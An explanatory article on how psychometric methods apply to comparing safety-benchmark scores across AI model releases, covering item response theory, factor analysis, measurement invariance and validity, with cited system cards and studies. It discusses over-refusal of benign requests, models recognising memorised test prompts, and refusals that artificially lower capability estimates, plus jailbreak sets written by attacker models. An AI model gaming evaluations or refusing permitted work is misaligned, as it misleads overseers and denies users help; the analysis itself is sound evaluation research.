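# Comparing AI Safety Scores Across Model Versions with a Fixed Set of Prompts

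## The comparison and what it assumes

AI developers test a language model for safety before they release it, and one of the cheapest tests is a fixed list of prompts, most of them requests that the model should decline or handle with care. The developer sends the same list to every new release, counts the safe responses and publishes the count next to the previous release's. Readers take a higher count to mean a safer model. That conclusion depends on assumptions about measurement that educational testers know well. To compare this year's pupils with last year's, an examination board has to establish that the two sets of marks mean the same thing, and testers have developed statistical methods for doing so over several decades. Those methods also apply to successive releases of an AI model, though they don't always fit well.

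Suppose the list has 400 prompts. One release gives a safe response to 340 of them, or 85%, and the next gives a safe response to 368, or 92%. Chance is an unlikely explanation. The totals leave open how many prompts changed sides: at one extreme 28 went from unsafe to safe and none went back, at the other 60 went one way and 32 the other. Even a split of 60 to 32 would come up less than once in a hundred times if neither release had an advantage on the prompts where they differ. (This treats the prompts as independent. Forty rewordings of one request are worth much less than forty requests.)

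So something changed, but the count alone does not show what. The newer release may have a stronger tendency to decline harmful requests. Or the tendency may be the same and the prompts may have become easier. If the list was in the training data, the newer release could have learned to recognise those particular wordings, and it would still comply with a harmful request worded differently. The scoring or the test conditions may also have changed. A developer can gain 28 safe responses without changing the model by switching to a more lenient grader or cutting answers off before the harmful part. All three kinds of change can happen at once and move the score in opposite directions, so the score can stay the same even when something has changed.

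### Items, judges and traits

An *item* is one prompt together with the rule for scoring the answer. The same prompt with a different rule is a different item. For example, "How do I open this lock without a key?" is one item if any instructions count as unsafe, and another if only help with an evident burglary counts as unsafe. A *suite* is the fixed set of items that every version receives. A *version*, or release, is one set of model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) together with the settings and system prompt the developer serves it with. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that come before the user's words.

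The *judge* scores the answers, and may be a person, a classifier or another language model. For GPT-5, OpenAI used language models to check each answer against the company's own policy on unsafe output. Revising such a policy can change the score even if every prompt and answer stays the same.

A safe response counts as 1 and anything else as 0. The results form a table with a row for each version and a column for each item. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Data* calls this table a "response matrix" and treats it as the basic data structure of all AI evaluation. The example above is a matrix with two rows and 400 columns.

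The 400 columns matter as evidence about a *construct*, the property that the score should measure, such as the tendency to decline harmful requests. No one can observe a tendency directly, so statisticians estimate a number from the responses and use it to represent the construct. This number is the *latent trait*, written θ (theta). The trait may not match the construct. For example, an evaluator may estimate θ very precisely and later discover that it mostly reflects an ability to spot test prompts.

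### From trait to response

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that give the probability of a safe response from the trait and the properties of the item. The simplest is the Rasch model:

P(safe) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as θ. When b equals θ, the probability of a safe response is σ(0) = 0.5. A version with θ = 1 has a probability of σ(1) = 0.73 of responding safely to an item with b = 0. On an item with b = 2, its probability drops to σ(−1) = 0.27. An item in a safety suite is "difficult" if a safe response is hard to get, as with a well-made jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's training to refuse).

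The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a, which sets how sharply the probability rises around the difficulty:

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b))

If a version's trait lies one unit above an item's difficulty, the probability of a safe response is σ(2) = 0.88 when a = 2 and σ(0.5) = 0.62 when a = 0.5. When a is near zero, the item is almost useless for comparing versions, because they all have about the same probability of responding safely to it.

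If we simplify the example by giving all 400 prompts a difficulty of 0, then in the Rasch model a score of 85% corresponds to θ = 1.73 and a score of 92% to θ = 2.44, so the trait appears to have risen by 0.71. But the formula depends only on the difference θ − b, so the expected score would also be 92% if θ had stayed at 1.73 and every difficulty had fallen from 0 to −0.71. A more lenient judge would have much the same effect as easier prompts. We cannot distinguish these cases from the two total scores, so interpreting the higher score as a rise in the trait assumes that the difficulties stayed the same. Psychometricians call the general assumption *measurement invariance*, meaning that versions with the same trait level have the same response probabilities.

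### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest conclusion someone might draw from the two scores is that the newer version answered these prompts more safely. That conclusion holds only if the judge applied the same rule to both versions under the same conditions and the developer sampled enough answers, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs.

The claim that the newer version has more of the trait goes further, because it also covers harmful requests of the same kind that no one has listed yet. It fails if the items in the suite have become easier for reasons specific to them.

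Most readers care about the claim that the newer version is safer in use, which can be false even when the other two claims are true. In the following invented breakdown of the example, the suite has far more prompts about weapons than about self-harm, but users make more harmful requests about self-harm.

| Kind of prompt | Items in suite | Safe, earlier version | Safe, newer version | Share of harmful requests in use |
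|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 300 | 250 | 288 | 5% |
| Self-harm | 100 | 90 | 80 | 95% |
| Total | 400 | 340 | 368 | 100% |

The suite score rises from 85% to 92%. But when requests are weighted by how often people make them, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer nearly doubles, from about 10% to about 19%.

The weighting makes a large difference with real figures as well. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by the share of real conversations that fall into that category. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 84.8% of prompts for sexual content. With the prevalences that they took from logged conversations, the first figure works out at about 1 failure in 100,000 queries and the second at about 900. (Their table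 has a lower value for sexual content, which their own formula does not reproduce.)

The harm a model can do depends on how severe its unsafe answers are as well as how often it gives them. Yu and colleagues point out that a recent model can produce a weapon design that GPT-2, from 2019, could not. The 32 unsafe answers from a stronger version may therefore do more damage than the 60 from a weaker one.

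### Who relies on the comparison

Developers make this comparison in the safety reports, or "system cards", that accompany a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the new model in its summary as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". The evidence it offers is that the model responded more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a collection of challenging requests. This supports the claim that the new model did better on those requests, but the summary's wording makes a much broader claim about higher-risk scenarios in general.

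OpenAI was more careful in the body of the card. It ran these evaluations without the safeguards it uses in production, and warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic and that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change. For example, in the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI's main metric covered only whether the model's output broke policy, while the Astra card's "safe completion rate" also covers the model's actions. OpenAI therefore prints fresh scores for older models beside the new ones. This is the right practice, although those scores may come from later versions of the older models than the ones it first released.

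Reported differences between versions can be very large. On its cyber jailbreak evaluations, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. The size of such a gap depends partly on how the prompts were chosen. For the fixed jailbreak set in the Astra card, which covers cybersecurity among other risks, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts to defeat its past models, and it says that those models' lower refusal rates are therefore expected. Choosing prompts because the old version fails on them creates part of the gap before the new version is tested. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it had kept out of the training data, which guards against Astra having merely learned one attacker's style but doesn't remove the bias from targeting past models.

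Smaller changes in score are harder to interpret. On one benchmark of requests about violent wrongdoing, four successive versions of OpenAI's Instant model scored 0.921, 0.959, 0.925 and 0.934, in a table OpenAI published with the GPT-5.5 version. The drop in the third score could be a real decline, or the second score could have been high by chance; OpenAI notes that the evaluations are subject to some variation. A finding of no change can be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performs comparably to Opus 4.8 on its safeguards evaluations, but equal scores support that conclusion only if the prompts measured safety in the same way for both models.

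Outside evaluators make the same comparison. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a benchmark of requests for help in evading biological screening. With the system-level classifiers switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused, although the corresponding checkpoint of GPT-6 Astra had refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Every variant with the full production safeguards also refused every request. Because results for "GPT-6.2 Astra" ranged from rare refusals to complete refusal on the same items, the definition of a version has to include the settings as well as the weights.

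Regulation gives the comparison a further use. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary route to compliance with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. Under Appendix 2.2 a provider may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

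- The provider foresees no materially different risk scenario from those of a "safe reference model", which will usually be one that has already passed a full assessment or was on the market before the Code.
- The model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
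- There are no known differences between the models, and no other reasonable grounds, that point to a material increase in risk.

The provider then no longer has to use independent external evaluators for that risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it can also be exempt from publishing summaries of the safety reports for such models.

Lower scores count as safer, which makes sense for benchmarks of dangerous capability but would be backwards for a suite that counts refusals. Otherwise, the test has the same logic and the same weakness as the 400-prompt example. If a newer model has learned to decline benchmark questions about pathogens, its score falls even though its knowledge hasn't changed. The drafters knew of this problem, and elsewhere in the chapter they ask for engineering support to find refusals "which might lead to artificially lowered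 capability estimates". They also require a safety margin for measurement error. A margin works well against random noise but helps little against a shift in the items whose size nobody has estimated. For that, the provider has to rely on the first and third conditions.

### How benchmarks define and maintain what they measure

Recent reviews suggest that few benchmarks can support this kind of conclusion. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only risks that their makers had defined in advance, typically with fixed prompts. In 79%, the main or only result is a proportion of passes and failures, and only 36 distinguish degrees of harm. They object that the usual language equates resistance to specific prompts with safety in general, which is the move from the first claim to the third.

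Safety benchmarks are also poorly maintained. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five benchmark developers for *Between Rigor and Reality* and argue that the field has no settled norms for revising or retiring a benchmark. Most benchmarks lack the version numbers and deprecation notices that software libraries carry, and people go on citing them after the conditions that made them valid have gone. One developer had put a benchmark online and never learned whether anyone used it. Another said that even clinical psychiatrists struggle to agree on what counts as harm, so the scoring rule itself is in dispute. The sample is small and was recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts, so it cannot show how common these problems are. But the participants from industry said that they rely on internal evaluations instead of published benchmarks, which is consistent with the system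 cards above, where many of the suites are the developer's own and outsiders cannot easily rerun them.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the widest of the reviews and covers language-model benchmarks of every kind. For it, 29 experts read 445 conference papers published up to 2024. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most would not have tested whether the difference between 368 and 340 could be due to chance. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and the reviewers give "harmlessness" as one example. About 61% described what they measured as a composite of several parts, in which case a single total can rise while one part gets worse.

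## Whether a safety suite measures one construct

Suppose version A of a model refuses 80% of the harmful requests in a suite and answers 90% of the benign ones, while version B refuses 95% and answers 75%. Both versions average 85%. A developer who publishes only the average would report no change, although B complies with a quarter as many harmful requests as A and refuses two and a half times as many benign ones.

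The Rasch and two-parameter models cannot describe this pair, because they have a single trait θ, and a version with more of it does better on every item. A suite's *dimensionality* is the number of traits needed to account for the responses. If one trait is enough, a higher total means more of that trait or easier items. If several are needed, the total mixes them, and a change in it does not show which trait changed.

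### How to count the traits

Two releases are too few to show how many traits a suite measures. With only two rows in the response matrix, any two scores that change have a correlation of +1 if they move in the same direction and −1 if they move in opposite directions. Researchers therefore collect responses from a large pool of models and look at which scores correlate across it.

*Factor analysis* starts from those correlations. With one factor f, the standardised score on benchmark j is

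x_j = λ_j f + e_j

The loading λ_j measures how closely benchmark j follows the factor, and e_j is the part specific to that benchmark. If these specific parts are unrelated to each other, two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 must correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Four benchmarks have six correlations but only four loadings, so a single factor can fail to reproduce the correlations. If it does, the analyst adds a second factor with its own loadings, and perhaps a third. Extra factors explain more of the variance even in random data, so the analyst cannot use the share explained to decide how many to keep. A common check, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the factor of the same rank in random data of the same size.

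*Multidimensional item response theory* (MIRT) works on single responses instead of benchmark scores. With two traits,

P(safe) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)

where a₁ and a₂ are the item's discriminations on the two traits and d sets how easy it is. If a₁ = a₂ = 1 and d = 0, a version with traits (2, 0) and a version with traits (0, 2) both have a probability of 0.88 of responding safely, so the item cannot tell them apart. If a₂ = 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.5. The analyst fits models with one, two and more traits and compares how well they predict responses left out of the fitting.

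### At least two traits in eight benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies both analyses to eight safety benchmarks. Of the 192 chat models from which responses were collected, 169 had complete responses on all eight benchmarks, and 134 of those also had a valid score for every item. The factor analysis used these 134. The researchers fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave each chat model eight ability estimates, and then looked for factors in the resulting 134-by-8 table.

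| Benchmark | What it tests | Scoring | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering benign requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
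| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Text-similarity measure | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String match | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm in health | String match | Contextual harm |

One factor explained 47% of the variance in the ability estimates, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The one-factor model fitted badly. The comparative fit index, for which the usual threshold is 0.95, was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three, and the researchers chose three. Refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm but only 0.01 with truthfulness.

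The evidence for more than one trait is much stronger than the evidence for three. One variant of parallel analysis retained three factors and another retained two. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted MIRT models directly to 5,055 items, adding a second dimension improved the log-likelihood of held-out models by 14,718, and adding a third improved it by 6,794. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, was best with two dimensions. The researchers treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

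Human tests tend to have thousands of respondents and far fewer items. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often departs from those conditions. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) applied factor analysis to more than 4,000 models from a public capability leaderboard, but every safety study discussed here has fewer than 200 models.

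The important result for versions A and B is that models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. The four refusal benchmarks therefore share one factor, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end from the other three. Refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones are largely the same tendency, which the usual scoring rewards on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and penalizes on OR-Bench-Hard.

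Converting all the invented scores to refusal rates shows this. Version A refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of benign ones, an average of 45%. Version B refuses 95% and 25%, an average of 60%, so it is a good deal stricter. The gap between the two rates, which measures how well a version separates harmful requests from benign ones, is 70 points for both versions. The published average of 85 equals 50 plus half of that gap, so it doesn't change when both rates rise or fall by the same amount.

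The trade-off is partial. Correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 mean that the benchmarks share between 45% and 59% of their variance, so some models may separate the two kinds of request better than others. A developer would presumably like to report progress on this, which requires both rates.

Even a suite drawn from a single benchmark can measure more than one trait. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) found in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* that one dimension was not enough for the items in HarmBench.

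### Safety scores that follow reasoning

Some benchmarks that developers classify as safety tests mostly reflect a model's general ability. In *BenchMIRT* (2026), the non-profit research institute Ai2 fitted a multidimensional statistical model to the responses of 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks, six of reasoning and ten of safety, without using those category labels. Two main dimensions emerged, which Ai2 calls general reasoning and safety.

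Most jailbreak benchmarks correlated with the safety dimension at about 0.9 in absolute value. Ai2's table lists these correlations as negative, but the direction of an estimated dimension is arbitrary, and Ai2 treats high scores on these benchmarks as a sign of safety. BBQ, which tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety.

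A BBQ-style item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons poorly. The example comes from *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which compared 56 benchmarks and found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias. The paper adds that BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

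WMDP tests dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and its safety score counts missing or wrong answers as safe. That score correlated with general reasoning at −0.89 and had no significant correlation with the safety dimension.

New releases usually reason better than the ones they replace. Adding BBQ to a suite therefore tends to raise the newer version's total, and adding WMDP tends to lower it, even if both versions are equally likely to help with harmful requests. The net effect depends on how many items of each kind the suite contains.

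Single benchmarks can also mix the safety and reasoning dimensions. XSTest has both harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful, and its score had a correlation of about 0.5 in absolute value with each dimension. In WildJailbreak, the harmful prompts were associated with safety, while the small benign set was associated more with reasoning, as were the copyright items in HarmBench.

Ai2 warns that the dimensions depend on the benchmarks included. The analysis included six reasoning tests, so a reasoning dimension is unsurprising. The single "safety" dimension does not contradict the finer division that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found among safety benchmarks alone. The models in the analysis were all released by March 2025, so the correlations may differ for current models.

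### Agreement that comes from the scoring

Psychologists have long checked whether a test measures what it is meant to measure by comparing it with other tests. Two tests of the same thing should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of something else (discriminant validity). Desai and colleagues applied this check to 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, using 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each one is supposed to measure, dropped eight that were saturated or sensitive to formatting, and correlated the model rankings on the rest.

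Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed fairly consistently, but safety benchmarks often did not. Within refusal, bias and safety detection, many pairs had correlations near zero or below it. The researchers also tested, for each pair, whether two separate traits predicted held-out responses better than one shared trait. They measured prediction by the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen fail. Among pairs with the same label, separate traits raised that chance by an average of 0.012 for capability benchmarks and 0.032 for safety benchmarks.

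The largest gain, 0.062, was between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks. Part of it may reflect their opposite directions, because a single shared trait in this model cannot represent an inverse relationship. But the rankings were also strongly inversely related, which supports the trade-off found in the eight-benchmark study with evidence from different models and tests.

Weak agreement between benchmarks need not mean that they are bad. Desai and colleagues point out that many safety concepts may inherently have several dimensions. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls validity across safety benchmarks "ill-posed", because the benchmarks target different harms rather than a single competence.

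The benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal did agree, but Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did. The coefficients were 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When the researchers reduced format to whether a language model did the scoring, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the shared concept no longer predicted agreement.

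This casts some doubt on the three factors in the eight-benchmark study. Language models scored all four benchmarks in the refusal factor. String matching, which looks for fixed phrases in the answer, scored only the two benchmarks in the contextual-harm factor. The remaining two benchmarks, one scored by a classifier and the other by text similarity, make up the truthfulness factor. They are TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a model should decline, which is an odd pairing if the factor is truthfulness. The factors may reflect the scoring methods as well as the content of the prompts, and these data cannot separate the two. The refusal trade-off is less doubtful, because a shared scoring method is more likely to produce positive correlations than negative ones.

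To separate the effect of a benchmark's prompts from the effect of its scoring, researchers have to pair the prompts with different scorers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from AI providers' usage policies and split each into its prompts and its scorer (the judge together with its rubric and threshold). They gave all five prompt sets to 13 open models and scored the same answers with every scorer, which made 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer.

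The unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points across scorers when the prompts were fixed, and 9.9 points across prompt sets when the scorer was fixed. The scorer mattered more than the prompt set for only 8 of the 13 models, and the researchers call the comparison suggestive. Some scorers differed widely on the same prompts. On the prompts from ForbiddenQuestions, one of the five benchmarks, its own scorer marked 97% of answers as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's scorer marked about 12%.

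A harsh scorer does not distort a comparison if it is equally harsh on both versions, but the rankings show that it often is not. The safest and least safe models kept their places under nearly every combination, but models in the middle changed rank, and one fine-tuned for finance ranged across nine of the thirteen positions. Successive releases of one product are probably closer to each other than the extremes in this study, which included models with their refusals deliberately removed. The choice of prompts and scorer could therefore decide which release looks safer.

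The agreement also depended on the kind of harm. Fraud rankings on different benchmarks correlated at 0.84. Privacy rankings correlated more strongly with rankings for other harms on the same benchmark (0.69) than with privacy rankings on other benchmarks (0.29). Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by name, so some of the disagreement may come from benchmarks that use the same word for different things. A developer's claim of better privacy behaviour would be ambiguous in the same way.

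### What a change in an index means

A defender of the single score can accept all of this and reply that a total does not have to measure one trait. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score for newborns, which is useful even though the five signs it adds up need not correlate. Similarly, a consumer price index can still be useful when rent and bread prices move in opposite directions. Stewart and colleagues grant that a composite can rank overall safety and that this is enough for some purposes.

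The reply is sound, and it means that factor analysis alone cannot discredit a composite. In an index, low correlations between the parts are no defect, and high ones suggest that some parts are redundant. But the meaning of a change then comes from the weights. If w is the weight on refusing harmful requests and 1 − w the weight on answering benign ones, the change from version A to version B is

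15w − 15(1 − w) = 30w − 15

The change in the total score depends on the mix of prompts, even when the answers to each kind of prompt are the same. With equal weights, the total doesn't change. In a suite with 200 harmful prompts and 100 benign ones, w is two thirds and the total rises by 5 points. With 100 harmful prompts and 200 benign ones, it falls by 5 points.

Safety suites often weight each kind of failure by the number of prompts someone was able to write for it, which is a poor reason to value one kind over another. A price index, by comparison, takes its weights from what households spend. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues make a related complaint that averaging several similar benchmarks gives extra weight to the behaviour they share.

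The weights in a safety index should reflect the consequences of each kind of error. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 dangerous-looking requests are harmful. Version B complies with 15 fewer of the harmful requests than version A but refuses 135 more of the 900 harmless ones, which is nine needless refusals for each harmful answer avoided. That may be a very good trade-off for requests for help with a nerve agent and a bad one for questions about household bleach. Reasonable people will choose different weights, so a developer who uses an index should publish its parts to let readers apply their own. The total rises under every set of positive weights only when no part gets worse and at least one improves.

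A composite can also be chosen because its parts correlate. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard as usually scored, the average correlation between the three was −0.18. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard so that refusals raised the score, the correlation rose to 0.78, and 25 well-chosen items were enough to reproduce the ranking of models almost perfectly. The reversed version is a much better scale statistically, but nobody should use it as a safety score, because a model that refuses everything gets top marks. It measures strictness, which a developer might well want to know separately.

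Even if the total is treated as an index, its parts must be comparable across model versions. If the harmful prompts have become familiar from training, the refusal score rises even if the model is no safer, and this raises the index.

### Whether the attribute has to exist

Whether such an index is also *valid* depends on the definition of validity, which testing theorists dispute. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, say that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. By this definition, correlation is not enough. For example, the number of stock apologies may correlate closely with refusal across a pool of models, but a developer could train a model to apologise and then comply, which would raise its count without making it refuse more.

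By this standard, the average of 85 measures "safety" only if variation in a single attribute causes the variation in that average. Refusal strictness is a more promising candidate, because developers train models to refuse and the training plausibly affects answers to harmful and harmless requests alike. But a factor summarizes correlations and does not establish a cause, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge about their own labels. A more direct test, which psychologists can rarely run on people, would be to train copies of one model to be more or less strict, keep everything else as similar as possible, and check whether the scores move as predicted.

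Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, offers a rival account, in which validity belongs to what people conclude from a score and do with it. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, argues that the evidence a tester needs depends on the details of the interpretation. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) sets out his approach at greater length. His account is closer to the profession's consensus. Under the American testing standards, validity depends on how far evidence and theory "support the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses of tests" (quoted in Shepard, 2016, *Evaluating test validity*).

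Kane's account allows a safety score to be an index. A developer could argue that a release is justified because the weighted failure rate has fallen. The argument would need evidence that the scorer is accurate, that the prompts represent users' requests and that the weights reflect the harm, but it would not need a hidden attribute called safety. Borsboom and colleagues would presumably call the rate a useful summary but not a measurement.

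When a developer compares releases, the wording of its claim usually determines what evidence it needs, so the dispute matters less than it first appears. A developer who says that a new version "has a stronger tendency to decline harmful requests" is claiming that such a tendency exists and that it produced the higher score. Kane's approach requires evidence for that claim, and the evidence would be much the same as Borsboom and colleagues demand. If the developer claims only that the failure rate changed, it needs less evidence.

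Even a real attribute that explains the differences between models may not explain the difference between two releases of one model. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, an earlier paper by Borsboom and others, argues that when a latent variable accounts for differences between people, the causal relation does not apply to the individual person. Conclusions about causes within a person require a model of what happens within that person. Refusal strictness was inferred from differences among 134 models from many developers. One product's next release may change in quite different ways, for instance by refusing less often and giving safe partial answers instead.

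## Measurement invariance and the problem of a single respondent

Anyone who reads a higher score as a rise in the trait assumes measurement invariance between the two versions. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a definition that the psychometrician William Meredith published in 1993. With X standing for the responses to all the items, the condition is

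P(X | θ, version) = P(X | θ)

Measurement invariance requires that, once a version's trait level is known, knowing which version it is doesn't help predict its responses. The two versions may have different trait levels, and a developer usually hopes they do, but the change of version must affect responses only through the trait. If item 212 was in the newer version's training data, the change of version can also affect the response to that item independently of the trait.

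### Levels of invariance

The full condition is hard to check, so psychometricians test a series of weaker ones, each of which adds a requirement to the one before. They usually state them for a linear model of the score on item j:

x_j = τ_j + λ_j θ + e_j

This is the one-factor model again, with loading λ_j and an added intercept τ_j, which is the expected score when θ = 0. The residual e_j has variance ψ_j. The levels of invariance between two groups of respondents, A and B, are as follows.

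| Level | Added requirement | In symbols | Comparison it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same items depend on the same traits | Same pattern of zero and non-zero λ_j | The structure of the suite, but no trait levels |
| Metric | The items depend on the trait equally strongly | λ_jA = λ_jB | How widely the trait varies, and how it correlates with other measures |
| Scalar | The expected scores at θ = 0 are equal | τ_jA = τ_jB | Average trait levels |
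| Strict | The residual variances are equal | ψ_jA = ψ_jB | Average trait levels, from scores with equal error variance |

Items scored 0 or 1 need a curve instead of a straight line, but the same levels of invariance apply. The two-parameter model is σ(a_j θ + d_j), where d_j = −a_j b_j. The discrimination a_j corresponds to the loading, and d_j to the intercept. There is no separate residual variance, because a response with probability P always has variance P(1 − P). If the responses are independent given θ, scalar invariance of these items is therefore equivalent to full invariance.

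Configural invariance would fail if the earlier version's answers depended only on its tendency to refuse, while the newer version's also depended on its ability to recognise a test. Metric invariance would fail if an item's discrimination fell from 2 to 0.5. A version one unit above the item's difficulty would then drop from a probability of 0.88 to 0.62, and a version one unit below it would rise from 0.12 to 0.38, so the change would lower the scores of strict versions and raise those of lax ones. Scalar invariance is the level most at risk when comparing releases. In the 400-prompt example, a fall of 0.71 in every difficulty could explain the whole rise from 85% to 92%. Such a fall would not change the structure or the discriminations, so a developer could establish metric invariance and still have no evidence that the trait had risen.

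Scalar invariance is a condition for comparing group averages, but two releases are two individuals. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that comparing individuals takes more. Under scalar invariance, respondents with the same trait have the same expected score. A person reading a score needs the reverse, that respondents with the same score have the same expected trait. Any one score is partly luck, so the best estimate of the trait lies between the value that the score suggests and the average of the respondent's group. Two respondents with equal scores can therefore have different expected traits if they come from different groups. If the average trait is 0 in group A and κ in group B, the member of group B has an expected trait that is higher by

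κ(1 − ω_B) + (ω_B − ω_A)C

Here ω is the reliability of the total score in each group, meaning the share of that score's variance that comes from the trait, and C is the distance of the score from group A's average, in units of the trait.

Sočan applies this to a ten-item questionnaire on resilience. The more educated respondents averaged 0.342 standard deviations higher on the trait, and their scores were less reliable (0.788 against 0.840). At the average score of the less educated group, where C = 0, the gap is 0.342 × 0.212, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which hardly matters. The gap became notable (above 0.2) only for scores of 12 or lower out of 40.

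Even a suite of 400 items may not be reliable enough to remove the problem, because reliability also depends on how much the respondents differ from each other. If a version's true rate of safe responses is 90%, its score on 400 items has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points from chance alone. In a pool of models whose true rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the reliability is 225 / (225 + 2.25) = 0.99. In a series of releases whose true rates have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it is only 0.5. The second case is realistic, since the four scores that OpenAI published for its Instant model have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, noise included. A suite that distinguishes very well between models from across the market may therefore distinguish badly between successive releases of one product, unless the developer samples each prompt many times.

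### From the same prompts to comparable scores

The usual argument for reading a higher score as a stronger tendency has eight steps once we write out the parts that developers leave unstated:

1. Both versions received the same prompts under the same conditions, and the developer sampled enough answers.
2. The judge applied the same rule to both versions, with the same errors.
3. Therefore the newer version responds safely to these prompts more often.
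4. The responses depend on a single trait, and more of it makes a safe response more likely on every item.
5. At any given trait level, both versions have the same probability of a safe response to each item.
6. Therefore the newer version has more of the trait.
7. The trait is the tendency to decline harmful requests.
8. Therefore the newer version has a stronger tendency to decline harmful requests.

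Invariance (step 5) does not follow from step 1, though developers tend to treat it as if it did. Even when the prompts are identical, the probability of a safe response depends on both the prompt and the model. Similarly, if one pupil saw an exam paper a week early, nobody would compare that pupil's mark with the others', even though they all sat the same paper.

Step 5 requires more than step 6 needs. Sočan notes that items may deviate in opposite directions as long as the sums of the loadings and of the intercepts stay equal, because the total score then has the same expected value at each trait level. A developer who wants to know only whether the trait rose can also tolerate some drift. If the difficulties fell by 0.3 and the apparent rise is 0.71, the trait still rose by 0.41. Psychometricians disagree about how much invariance a comparison requires, but every answer requires some evidence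 about the size of the drift, which two total scores don't provide.

Step 7 can fail even when step 5 holds. A suite might measure strictness in exactly the same way in both versions, so that the developer compares strictness correctly but mislabels it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, describes the inference from "passed 430 of 500 questions" to "has strong reasoning ability" as a claim that the score generalises to differently worded items, other formats and real use. When comparing two versions, invariance is necessary for that inference but not sufficient.

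### Claims about these prompts alone

A developer could avoid all of this by stopping at step 3. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) recommend first deciding whether a claim concerns a criterion, roughly an outcome one can observe directly, or a construct. "The newer version complied with fewer of these 400 requests" is a claim about a criterion. It requires steps 1 and 2, but it doesn't require measurement invariance because it isn't about a trait.

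This is correct, and sometimes it is the claim worth making. If a jailbreak is circulating online, the developer wants to know whether the new version resists that exact text, much as a programmer reruns the test for a bug that was already fixed.

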